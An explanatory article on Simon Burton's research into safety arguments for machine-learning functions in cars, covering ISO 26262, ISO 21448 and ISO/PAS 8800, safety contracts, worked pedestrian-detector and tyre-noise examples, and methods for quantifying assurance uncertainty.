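# Simon Burton on safety arguments for machine learning in cars

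## Simon Burton, safety cases and the limits of the car safety standards

Simon Burton is a safety engineer who works on how to argue, with evidence, that a vehicle function built with machine learning is safe enough to release. He completed a doctorate on the verification of safety-critical software at the University of York in 2001. After about two decades in industry, including posts at DaimlerChrysler and Bosch, he became scientific director for safety assurance at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. He now holds York's Chair of Systems Safety. According to the University of York's *Our team* page, he also convenes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) working group on safety and AI for road vehicles, and led the development of ISO/PAS 8800, the ISO specification on that subject.

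A self-driving car has to find people, vehicles and lane markings in camera images. Engineers mostly use neural networks for this task, which the networks learn from labelled examples. Nobody writes rules for telling a child from a litter bin, so nobody can check the trained network against them. The car industry's safety standards were developed for software that people write line by line. Since 2017 Burton has studied what could replace the missing check, and he proposes a safety case.

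### Safety cases

A safety case, or assurance argument, is a structured, checkable argument that a system is acceptably safe. It consists of claims, the evidence for them and the assumptions under which they hold. Conformity with a standard can be part of the evidence, but the engineers still have to explain why the whole argument shows that the system is acceptably safe, and a reviewer can challenge any step of the explanation.

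Burton draws his arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation in which a claim (a "goal") branches into narrower claims until each branch ends in a piece of evidence (a "solution"). Side boxes hold the context. Written out as text, a tiny invented example for a parking brake might run:

- Goal: the parking brake holds the car on every slope in its specification.
- Context: slopes of up to 20%, with the car at its maximum permitted weight.
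- Solution: the report of holding tests on a 20% slope at that weight.

Putting the context in its own box makes gaps hard to overlook. A reviewer would immediately ask about ice, or about a brake after ten years of use.

For an automated driving function, much of the context is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions engineers design the system for. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the narrow ODD of BMW's Personal Pilot L3. The system lets drivers take their eyes off the road, but only in motorway traffic jams and at no more than 60 km/h.

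A specification leaves things out, however narrow the domain. Burton uses the term semantic gap for the difference between the behavior designers intend for a system and its specified behavior. Werling and colleagues give an everyday example without using the term. If the specification doesn't require a car to slow down for potholes, a car that hits one at full speed has not violated the specification, and the safety process will never produce a measure against this.

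Machine learning makes the gap harder to see. In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) treat the training data as containing the actual specification. Dangerous situations are often rare in such data, either because they seldom happen or because staging them would put people at risk. The network then learns least about these situations, which are the most important for safety, and no document records that the data has too few examples of them.

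### ISO 26262 and learned weights

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards from faults in hardware and software, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake. Engineers work out what could happen if a function malfunctioned and give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with stricter methods for higher levels. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists what the standard requires for software: written safety requirements, verification of the units alone and together, and tests of the embedded program. Developers must also control changes and justify their confidence in their tools and in any software they take from elsewhere.

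Software verification methods include coding guidelines, which rule out error-prone constructions, and code coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have run. Burton and his co-authors argued in 2017 that neither carries over to neural networks. A network's program is short and regular, mostly multiplication of matrices, and a single test image may run nearly every line of it. The network's behaviour depends on its learned weights, which are the numbers in those matrices. A team could therefore follow every coding rule and reach full coverage even if the network had never recognised a pedestrian.

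Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann kept conformity with ISO 26262 as a precondition, because processors still fail and the code around the network still has bugs. But since nobody can fully define the operating conditions of "open context" systems at design time, they concluded that engineers must argue safety from "first principles", with adherence to a standard as one part of the argument. *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, also published in 2017, instead recommended changing the standard to accommodate machine learning.

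Werling and colleagues, engineers with experience of a production system, have since found a further difficulty. Under ISO 26262, developers are expected to resolve every error they find. One example is a requirement that a car detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and measure the distance to within one metre. No current perception system meets this every time. More testing will reveal more violations, and developers can make them rarer but cannot promise that none remain. The standard allows for a failure rate in hardware, which breaks at random, but has no comparable treatment for a perception function that nearly always works.

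### Hazards without a fault

The companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It addresses hazards that arise because a function is not good enough, even though nothing has broken, and hazards from foreseeable misuse. Its two main concepts are the functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the specification or performance of a function, and the triggering condition, which is a circumstance in the environment that exposes that weakness. For example, a camera-based detector might cope badly with glare, which harms nobody on most days. But when the car turns into low sun, the detector misses a cyclist and the car does not brake, even though no part is faulty.

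Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that the standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers focus on the two hazardous areas. They reduce the risk of known hazardous scenarios by changing the function, for instance by improving a sensor or adding a second one, and they search for unknown hazardous scenarios by testing under varied conditions.

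Burton thinks this model suits machine learning better than the model of faults. A network that overlooks a pedestrian is usually running exactly as its developers trained it. But the model fits some triggers less well than others. An engineer can name a condition such as low sun, look for it and stage it. Burton and his co-authors also discussed adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary to a person but that a network classifies quite differently and with high confidence. These also involve a trigger, but nobody can write it into a list of scenarios in advance.

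In 2017, when SOTIF was still in development, Burton objected that it was aimed mainly at driver assistance. This was a serious limitation, because an assistance system has a driver to fall back on. Werling and colleagues illustrate the point with lane keeping. A simple limit on steering force prevents swerves too violent for a driver to correct, and the driver corrects gentler drifting. The maker might then accept one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours and demonstrate that rate in road tests. Without a driver, the same failure could be fatal, and the tolerable rate becomes far too low to demonstrate in road tests.

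ISO issued a provisional version, ISO/PAS 21448, in 2019. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) still saw no consensus on how to demonstrate the performance of machine learning in automated driving. The full standard followed in 2022, and the objection about driver assistance does not apply to it in its original form. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes ISO 21448 as applicable to automation levels 1 to 5, from simple assistance to cars that need no driver anywhere.

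Burton's other objection has held up better. The standard gives little guidance on how to turn a risk target for the vehicle into requirements on a model and its data. Someone has to work out from a tolerable number of collisions what share of pedestrians a detector may miss, and from that how many night-time images the training set needs. Werling and colleagues, who write from BMW's side, agree. They say ISO 21448 proposes such a breakdown for cars that drive without supervision but "stays vague on how to accomplish that".

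Their paper includes a small calculation that shows what a breakdown can achieve. Three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the chance of a miss at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake only if two or more sensors miss the same person. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of that is

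p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one encounter in 90,000. To support the same figure by testing the whole car as a closed box, the team would need around 100,000 successful stops without a single failure, a hundred times as much data. All of the saving depends on independence. Werling and colleagues assume it for a first analysis because the three sensors work on different physical principles, but weather that degrades two of them at once would spoil the result. A target for the vehicle therefore produces more than a target for each component. It also produces assumptions about how the components fail together, and the safety case has to defend those too.

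### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, a 172-page document published in December 2024, is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues when an industry needs guidance before a full International Standard is ready. According to ISO, it applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and it covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI element, systematic errors or random hardware errors. It concentrates on machine learning. It is broader than the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, which concerns functions that must understand their surroundings through sensors. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, which ISO 21448 does not cover.

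Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a function of this more modest kind, a model that estimates the remaining charge of a car battery. That specification covers the trained model and the AI system that contains it. ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and any component that is not itself a model, even a filter that prepares the model's input. In their design, a simple monitor without AI reads voltage and temperature and can block the model's output before the battery overheats. Conventional methods can then cover much of the risk, but the model itself still has to avoid errors such as a constant offset or a value that sticks at a plausible level.

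The specification describes an iterative development cycle. Engineers responsible for the whole system assign safety requirements to the AI system, and the AI team gathers data, trains the model and tests it. If the AI system cannot meet a requirement, perhaps because suitable data are scarce or the model generalises poorly to new conditions, the requirement goes back to the system engineers. They may narrow the operating conditions, add a different type of sensor or build in redundancy. A failed test may therefore change what the car is supposed to do, whereas with ordinary software it usually leads to a change in the code.

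The document has a separate clause on datasets, which go through much the same stages as an engineered component: safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. This clause is the part of the document closest to Burton's point that the data contain the specification.

Engineers use the safety analyses chiefly to find insufficiencies. In the procedure Skoglund and colleagues describe, when a test exposes an error, engineers estimate how much it matters for safety and search for the root cause in the requirements, the data or the model's design. They then choose measures to prevent, detect or control the error. Engineers still use older techniques such as fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes behind it. Further clauses cover monitoring after release and trust in the software tools used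 for training.

The document sets no general pass mark because, as ISO explains in the introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. It concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. This approach, which now has ISO's authority, is close to what Burton and his co-authors proposed in 2017.

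*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) criticizes this openness. It calls the specification "strictly non-prescriptive" and argues that developers learn what they must achieve but not how to verify or quantify it. The description is fair, although ISO left the methods open on purpose.

Werling and colleagues make a more basic objection. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken the vehicle's risk target down into measurable performance requirements and assigned them to the AI component, and they argue that the older standards do not provide this for cars that drive without supervision. They are recommending their own framework, but BMW has used it to develop a product and get it approved. The specification partly supports their objection, since it excludes hazard and risk analysis from its scope. However, it has a long clause on deriving requirements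 for the AI system, with guidance on metrics and thresholds, so the missing step is the earlier one, from the vehicle to the AI system. A month after their paper, ISO published a companion document on complete driving systems, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), with an annex that applies the principles of ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026. It has dropped an earlier plan for a new two-part version with the same provisional status, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two projects to replace the specification with full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will set out definitions and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements, on which later parts can build for particular methods such as machine learning. Both projects are at the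 start of the ISO process. Since June 2026, the working group on safety and AI has also been preparing a technical report, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). Worked cases may address the critics' concerns better than another set of principles would.

### The "4+1" principles

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) ask which gaps must close before AI-based systems can reach an integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. They compare current practice with the "4+1" principles of software safety, which Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly set out at York in 2013. Burton helped to write the specification for the field he is assessing, and Hawkins and Habli are his colleagues.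 However, the difficulty with each principle is also visible in his earlier work and in that of engineers who were not involved in the comparison.

Safety requirements for software must address what the software contributes to the hazards of the whole system. This is difficult for a learned function because of the semantic gap and the missing breakdown of risk targets. If engineers don't know how many missed pedestrians are tolerable for the vehicle, they are partly guessing when they set a requirement for the detector.

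Engineers must then preserve the intent of those requirements as they refine them into more detailed ones. In conventional software, this process ends in a design and code that a reviewer can compare with the requirement above it. With machine learning, it ends in a collection of images and labels. A requirement to detect people in all weathers becomes a certain number of pictures taken in rain, and a reviewer cannot tell from the collection whether that number preserves the intent.

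The finished software must also satisfy its requirements. Skoglund and colleagues note that engineers cannot verify this for most machine learning by inspecting the model or by formal proof, because the model is largely opaque. That leaves testing, which gives a rate with a margin of error for the conditions sampled. BMW's pedestrian requirement shows how much this differs from the traditional pass-or-fail verdict.

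Another principle requires developers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software introduces beyond what its requirements specify. In code written by a programmer, a reviewer can find such side effects by reading the code. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann warned that a network can come to depend on hidden features of its training set-up, such as a particular camera lens or mounting height, and perform worse when the maker reuses it in a different type of car. Mitigation is easier than identification, because a monitor like the one in the battery study can stop some dangerous outputs even if nobody knows why the model produced them. But a monitor helps only where a simpler check exists, and there is no equally simple check for whether the road ahead is empty.

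The "+1" concerns confidence, which must match the risk that the software contributes. For conventional software, ISO 26262 sets more demanding methods at ASIL D than at ASIL A. ISO/PAS 8800 largely leaves each project to argue how much evidence is enough, so two competent teams could reach different answers for the same detector. Burton's later work addresses this doubt about the argument itself, which he calls assurance uncertainty. In the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024), he said that AI brings a high degree of uncertainty into safety assurance, but that he sees a path to introducing it gradually into high-integrity systems. The 2025 paper is about as cautious. Its proposed extensions to current practice "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps if engineers combine them in one framework.

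## What a safety argument for a pedestrian detector must show

Burton's recurring example is a camera-based detector that marks where people are in an image, so that the car can brake for them.

### The claims of 2017

The top claim in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, labelled G1, is that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in the object detector is acceptable. ISO 26262 still covers hardware and software faults.

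Judging G1 requires knowing what the detector has to achieve. The paper's sample requirement is to locate a person from a distance X1 with a lateral accuracy X2, a false negative rate X3 (missed people) and a false positive rate X4 (people who are not there). The paper does not give values for these variables, which may vary with the car's speed or the time left before a collision. They also depend on the rest of the car. For example, detecting someone 10 metres ahead is enough only if the car can stop within 10 metres.

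Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann then list three assumptions. A1 concerns the environment, such as which objects occur and how often. If the maker assumed few children and the car passes a school every morning, A1 is false. A2 concerns the inputs, for example that the camera's resolution is good enough to detect a person 100 metres away. A3 is that the chosen type of network could meet the requirements, given the right settings and training data. A sceptic would doubt much of this, and by 2022 Burton expected the maker to justify it.

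Five sub-claims support G1, each directed at one cause of insufficiency:

- G2: the environment is well defined and the training data reflect it, including rare events such as a child running into the road.
- G3: the detector still works when the world drifts away from the training data. People's appearance changes over the years, and drivers may behave differently around automated cars.
- G4: the detector behaves uniformly across critical classes of situations. A change to the image that a human would hardly notice must not make a woman on a crossing disappear.
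- G5: the detector tolerates differences between the training set-up and the car. The car's camera software might apply an image filter that the training images never went through.
- G6: the detector tolerates changes to the system around it. This covers reuse in another type of car, and after an update the detector must still handle every situation that the old version handled safely.

Engineers who sort the argument by cause know what evidence to look for, but their argument is incomplete if they leave a cause off the list. The paper suggests evidence for the sub-claims, including tests on synthetic images and plausibility checks against radar. It contains no experiment, and Burton and his co-authors did not regard the example as a complete safety case.

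### The safety contract

The 2017 paper also recommended specifying each component by contract. Two years later, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues put the contract for a learned model into symbols in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*. Written as an implication, it is

∀i∈I. A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Here I is the set of all possible inputs, A(i) means that input i satisfies the stated assumptions, M(i) is the model's output for that input, and G is the guarantee. The formula means that the output meets the guarantee for every input that satisfies the assumptions. A contract might require, for instance, that the detector draw a box around any person who stands within 40 metres with at least half of the body visible.

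If the detector makes an error on an input outside the contract's assumptions, it does not violate the contract. A maker could therefore make the detector appear better by adding the assumption "it is not raining at night", but another part of the car would then have to prevent the car from driving on rainy nights.

One counterexample refutes the contract, and testers can search for one deliberately. Proving the contract is much harder. A single high-definition colour image consists of about 6.2 million numbers (1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each), so any test set covers only a tiny part of I. Real detectors also miss people, so "for every input" would usually be false.

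Burton (2022) therefore replaces the proof with a probability in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. Let P(i) be the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain. The system is acceptably safe if

(sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G both hold) ÷ (sum of P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC,

where AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable probability that the system meets its guarantee. It may seem odd to speak of probability at all, because a trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input. Pai (2025) explains this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on emergency braking for aircraft that uses much the same weighted sum. The chance lies in which inputs turn up.

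An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that 99% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in clear daylight, where the detector misses 0.1% of them, and 1% happen in rain at night, where it misses 10%. The true miss rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%.

A test in daylight alone would give 0.1%, half the true figure. A test set split evenly between the two conditions would give about 5%, 25 times the true figure. The even split is still useful because it contains enough rainy nights to measure the 10% properly. The testers can then weight the results by how often each condition occurs, but they have to know those frequencies. If rainy nights actually account for 3% of encounters, the true miss rate is 0.4%, and the testers could not detect the mistake from the test images.

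Burton accepts that automated driving is too complex for anyone to fully describe how often each input occurs, so every measured failure rate is an approximation. In practice, he divides the number of failures by the number of inputs tested. This treats all inputs as equally likely, so he advises choosing test inputs that reflect the expected mix of conditions.

Real detectors show the same effect. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, split a contract into one guarantee per driving situation and tested a current detector on a public collection of road images. The detector found 65% of the labelled people on clear days, 58% on rainy nights and 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Over all 24,650 people the figure was again 65%, because the difficult conditions contributed so few people. Twenty-two people are too few to establish a rate for fog, but the result still gives the maker a reason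 to collect more data there or keep the car out of it, which could not be seen from the overall figure.

### Why believe the test?

A test result therefore needs its own justification. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed moving such justifications into a separate "confidence argument". When engineers mixed them into the main argument, it tended to grow so large that reviewers overlooked its weaknesses. In the diagram, a small black square on a connecting line, called an assurance claim point, marks each step that needs a confidence argument. It can sit on the inference from sub-claims to a claim, on a piece of context such as a list of hazards, or on a piece of evidence. In the confidence argument, engineers give reasons for believing the step, identify what remains unknown and explain why the remaining doubt is tolerable.

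Burton and colleagues placed six of these points in their argument for a learned model. Two concern whether the assumptions are valid and whether the performance target is strict enough for the car to be safe, and both require knowledge of the whole vehicle. The other four concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the evidence from the tests.

The team has to show that the test data can expose faults and that it represents the operating domain. These aims can conflict. In the rainy-night example, the even split is better at exposing the weakness, but the 99-to-1 split matches actual driving conditions. For the evidence, the team has to show that a good score goes with good performance under the contract, and that the score holds for untested inputs even when nobody knows what causes the failures.

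The 2019 paper includes an experiment on whether a test set can expose faults. One requirement was that the detector find people who are partly hidden, for example behind street furniture or a pram. Burton and colleagues looked inside the network instead of taking the usual approach, which would be to put some partly hidden people into the test set and count the misses. They trained SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network, on CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes with labelled pedestrians. Each layer contains many feature channels, which respond to particular patterns in the image, and the team looked for channels that responded to the lower body. They counted a channel as active if its average value over the lower part of a pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the whole image.

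They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in the 383 test images from Munich. The ten channels they list were active in about 80 to 85% of cases without the mask and in 5 to 25% with it. The largest drop was from 84.6% to 5%.

The network had evidently learned features tied to legs and feet. A test set that includes "partly hidden people" may therefore miss a weakness, depending on which part of the body is hidden. If most of the examples show people standing behind other people's shoulders, testers will learn little about how well the network detects someone behind a parked car. Counting misses would not reveal the cause either. Testers should vary which body part is covered, and by how much.

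The percentages describe activity inside the network, and the results do not include how many masked pedestrians the detector missed, so the experiment does not measure a failure rate. The team selected the channels because they responded to the lower body, so a drop in activity was to be expected when the legs were hidden. Finding out whether the network depends too heavily on those channels would require counting detections with different parts of the body covered.

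The same paper also assesses a technique that searches exhaustively for small image changes that would fool a network. Its result is sound for the region searched around a particular image. However, the result depends on which images the team starts from, and its relation to performance on the road is unclear. Burton and colleagues concluded that existing methods provided evidence "of only limited value" for a safety case.

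### From cause to failure

In 2022 Burton described how a weakness in the data can lead to a collision. He adapted an established model of dependable computing, in which a fault leads to an erroneous state, which leads to a failure. In his version, a cause such as poor training data produces an insufficiency in the machine learning model. When a triggering condition exposes the insufficiency, the model makes an error. The error becomes a system failure only if later processing does not catch it and an unsafe action can follow.

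His table for a pedestrian detector contains a row on false negatives, which can be followed through the chain with the rainy night as an illustration:

1. **Cause:** the task is under-specified and nobody can check every case. No one noticed, say, that the data contain hardly any people in dark clothes on wet roads.
2. **Insufficiency:** the model does not generalise to such people.
3. **Error:** on a rainy night, the detector misses a man crossing the road.
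4. **Failure:** nothing else in the system notices him, and the car does not brake.

The row also lists countermeasures for design and for operation. During design, the team balances the training set and measures how much of the described operating domain it covers. On the road, the system compares the camera's result with data from other sensors. The metric is diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that this comparison detects. In the invented example, if the comparison caught 90% of the misses on rainy nights and none in daylight, the overall miss rate would fall from 0.2% to about 0.11%. As in the three-sensor calculation, the gain would be smaller if rain disturbed the other sensors as well as the camera.

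Burton sorts the evidence for a safety argument into four kinds. The first is direct measurement of the failure rate, which must be more exact when the tolerable rate is lower. The second is evidence about properties of the model, such as its robustness to sensor noise or how its errors are distributed. Later processing can often filter out isolated errors, but a run of consecutive errors is harder to detect. Later processing also tends to catch false alarms more easily than missed people, so a maker may reasonably accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. An average score hides these differences. The masking experiment is also evidence of this second kind, though Burton cautions that such introspection may not directly measure anything that leads to errors.

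Evidence about run-time measures shows how many of the remaining errors the system catches while driving. Evidence about design-time measures concerns what the team can still change, such as the selection of training data, the type of network or the conditions in which the car may drive. The team repeats this process until the argument is convincing. Burton expects that for many applications it will not be convincing unless the maker requires less of the system.

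Burton concludes that none of the four kinds of evidence is normally sufficient by itself. A low measured failure rate is more credible if the team knows what causes the failures, and a run-time check is more useful if they know which errors it has to catch. Even a good combination does not prove that the real failure rate is low enough. In his formula, the arrow from the evidence to that conclusion has the subscript "ind", for inductive, and he calls this step a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible. The formula provides no way to measure the leap, so two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the car.

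### Putting numbers into the requirement

The requirements in all three papers lack the numbers they need. The 2017 paper uses the placeholders X1 to X4, the 2019 paper leaves the percentages of missed and falsely reported people unspecified, and the 2022 paper has a detection rate "sufficient to avoid collisions" over N images. Pai describes the same gap in aviation, where guidance does not explain how to derive a model's performance targets from a safety target for the aircraft.

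AMLAS, York's method for assuring machine learning, sets out where such numbers belong. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which run from scoping and requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. Each stage has a reusable argument pattern in GSN. AMLAS is easier for a project team to adopt than Burton's arguments because it follows the order of development, while his start from the causes of failure. Hawkins (2025) uses the AMLAS stop-sign example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. In that example, the detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

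Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), including Burton, thought the AMLAS guidance on writing such requirements was too general. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, they worked out a full chain of numbers for a lane-marking detector that helps keep a car centred in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Leaves the safe part of the lane with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
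| Perception | Misjudges the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for no more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Learned model | Recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

Recall is the share of the markings present that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. The limit is on consecutive bad frames because errors are more dangerous when they persist. One bad frame hardly matters, but 143 in a row last about 1.4 seconds at the implied rate of 100 frames per second, and the car travels 44 metres in that time.

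The step from long runs of errors to single frames is the weakest in the argument. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of a run of 143 bad frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. One bad frame makes the next more likely, so they let the error probability grow by 5% from frame to frame and get a limit of 2.7% for the initial error rate. Multiplying 143 probabilities that start at 2.7% and grow in this way reproduces their figure. But the probabilities exceed one after about 75 frames, so the model needs correcting.

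The paper also allows the detector to report no marking in up to 79.8% of frames, but in fewer than 94 in a row. The limit of 94 fits the assumption that frames are independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But successive video frames are not independent, because worn paint that the detector misses in one frame will usually still be there in the next.

The requirements also depend on judgement. An error rate of 2.7% corresponds to an accuracy of 97.3%, but the accuracy requirement is only 88.9%, which the paper calls a practical lower bound after allowing for other safeguards and for test results. The limits on recall and precision are still based on the 2.7%. The figures 0.910 and 0.995 are therefore less firm than three decimal places suggest, and the full derivations are still to come in a later paper. Even so, a reviewer can find the exact step to dispute, which was impossible with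 X3.

The thresholds also cover only a first set of operating conditions. The plan is to add other sets, such as rain, one at a time until the sets cover everything in the operational design domain that affects the model. AMLAS states performance and robustness as separate requirements, whereas in this argument robustness means meeting the performance requirements in each set of conditions.

A safety argument for a pedestrian detector would also need to distinguish misses by how dangerous they are. Missing a person on the pavement may have no consequences, while missing one in the car's path could be fatal, but an ordinary recall figure counts the two misses equally. Shahbeigi and colleagues mention this distinction but do not work it out.

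## How strong the evidence is for a tyre-noise classifier and a recall score

Burton's fullest published case for a real vehicle function is in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (2021), which he wrote with Kurzidem and other colleagues. Three of its authors worked at Porsche. The paper describes a classifier that judges from tyre noise whether the road is dry, a much simpler task than finding pedestrians.

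### The tyre-noise classifier

Microphones in the wheel housings record the tyre noise, and the chassis and powertrain controls use the classifier's output to adapt to the available grip. "Dry" means nothing lies between the tyre and the road surface.

The safety requirement covers only one of the classifier's two possible errors, reporting "dry" on a wet road, because the controls may then rely on grip that the tyres don't have. Reporting "not dry" on a dry road makes the car behave more cautiously than it needs to.

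In an earlier version, the chassis function limited how much the classifier could influence the car. The hazard analysis then required only "quality management", the category below ASIL A, for which ordinary quality processes are enough. The team wanted to loosen those limits to get more benefit from the classifier. This raised the requirement to ASIL B, so the hardware and software had to follow the ISO 26262 methods for that level. But the standard does not specify how often a learned classifier may mistake a wet road for a dry one, so the team also needed a safety case for the classifier's accuracy.

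The algorithm, adaptive generalised learning vector quantisation (AGLVQ), compares each new sound with stored examples called prototypes:

1. In training, it reduces each recording to a set of numerical features and learns a prototype for "dry" and one for "not dry", as far apart as possible.
2. The engineers set a maximum distance from the "dry" prototype.
3. A fitted polynomial shifts this prototype to suit the current driving situation.
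4. On the road, the algorithm measures the distance between the new sound and the shifted prototype. If the distance is within the limit, the answer is "dry". Otherwise it is "not dry".

An unfamiliar sound will usually be far from the "dry" prototype, so the system will give the safe answer, "not dry". The system also combines predictions from several microphones and several moments before it reports "dry", and chooses "not dry" when they conflict.

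The prototypes have the same form as the processed audio signals, so acoustics experts could check whether they looked like signals from dry and wet roads. The classifier's behaviour is also smooth, in that a slight change in a sound moves it only slightly relative to the prototypes and can change the answer only near the boundary between dry and wet. Adversarial examples show that this isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Because the behaviour is smooth, the team could study factors such as tread depth with far fewer road tests.

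The team's model of the operating domain listed properties of the tyres, the road surface and the medium that carries the sound. There were too many possible combinations to test, so experts narrowed them down. For example, the team tested only the smallest and largest tyre sizes because they found no sign that size interacted with the other factors. They then ran field tests as a check and refined the domain model whenever a result did not fit it.

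The analysis also found that a single "dry" prototype generalised poorly to completely new road surfaces. In some situations the polynomial moved the prototype towards the sounds of wet roads, which made a false "dry" more likely. The algorithm had no good measure of its own uncertainty, so the team proposed adding one, along with a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

Burton and colleagues considered the case convincing, but they left open how detailed the domain model must be and what statistical results would justify ending testing. They reported no rate of false "dry" answers. The judgement that the case was convincing was still the developers' own, and they recommended that a qualified third party examine the argument.

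### Doubt that has a number and doubt that has none

Burton calls what remained open "assurance uncertainty", a lack of knowledge, and so of confidence, about whether a safety case is complete and valid. This differs from the risk itself, because a classifier may be very safe even when the argument for its safety is weak.

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace this doubt to three sources: the task and its environment, which may be too complex to specify fully; the data, which may be inaccurate or incomplete; and the model, whose behaviour may be hard to predict. Doubt about the environment carries over to the data, because nobody can show that a dataset covers a domain without a proper description of that domain.

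Some of this doubt can be quantified. If a detector misses 10 people out of 500, a margin of error can be calculated for its miss rate. But the margin is meaningful only if the 500 resemble the people the car will meet, and judging that requires knowing what kinds of people and situations exist. Burton and Herd describe these doubts using a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. The lower two levels cover random variation and statistical confidence. The third covers whether the evidence is complete and relevant. The fourth covers whether anyone understands the structure of the problem well enough to calculate at all, and at that level only qualitative judgement is possible.

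They give the example of a pedestrian detector whose developers cannot fully define what a pedestrian looks like. More test images will not resolve this problem, but the developers could instead require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, or restrict where it drives.

Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing case may be possible if the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or if the system is opaque but the task is simple and well defined. They consider such a case inconceivable with current methods when the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. The tyre-noise classifier had an algorithm that engineers could inspect and a yes-or-no task, while a neural network that detects pedestrians in city traffic has neither.

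### Subjective logic

Burton and Herd next tried to calculate with some of the doubt. They used subjective logic, a method of reasoning in which an "opinion" about a claim has three parts: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. For r successes and s failures in a test,

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

W is a constant, normally 2, that determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. Nine successes in ten tests give b = 0.75, d = 0.08 and u = 0.17. With 900 successes in 1,000 tests, the success rate is the same but u falls to 0.002.

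The expected success rate is b + a × u, where the base rate a is the probability assumed without evidence, usually one half. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability curve for the true success rate, which gives a 95% interval.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, added a step called trust discounting. Suppose a second opinion, with the parts b₂, d₂ and u₂, expresses how far the test itself can be trusted. The discounted result is

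b′ = b₂ × b, d′ = b₂ × d, u′ = d₂ + u₂ + b₂ × u.

Distrusting the test therefore makes us less certain about the detector. If half the labels in a test set were unreliable, we would know less about how good the detector is, but that wouldn't be a reason to think it is bad.

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, by Burton and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to a recall score. The example builds on *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024). The target is 98% recall, and the test produced 39,800 passes and 200 failures, a recall of 99.5%. A check of 1,000 labels found 997 correct, and a supplier provided a figure for how representative the data are. Adjusting for both lowers the recall to 98.76%, and the lower end of its 95% interval is below the target.

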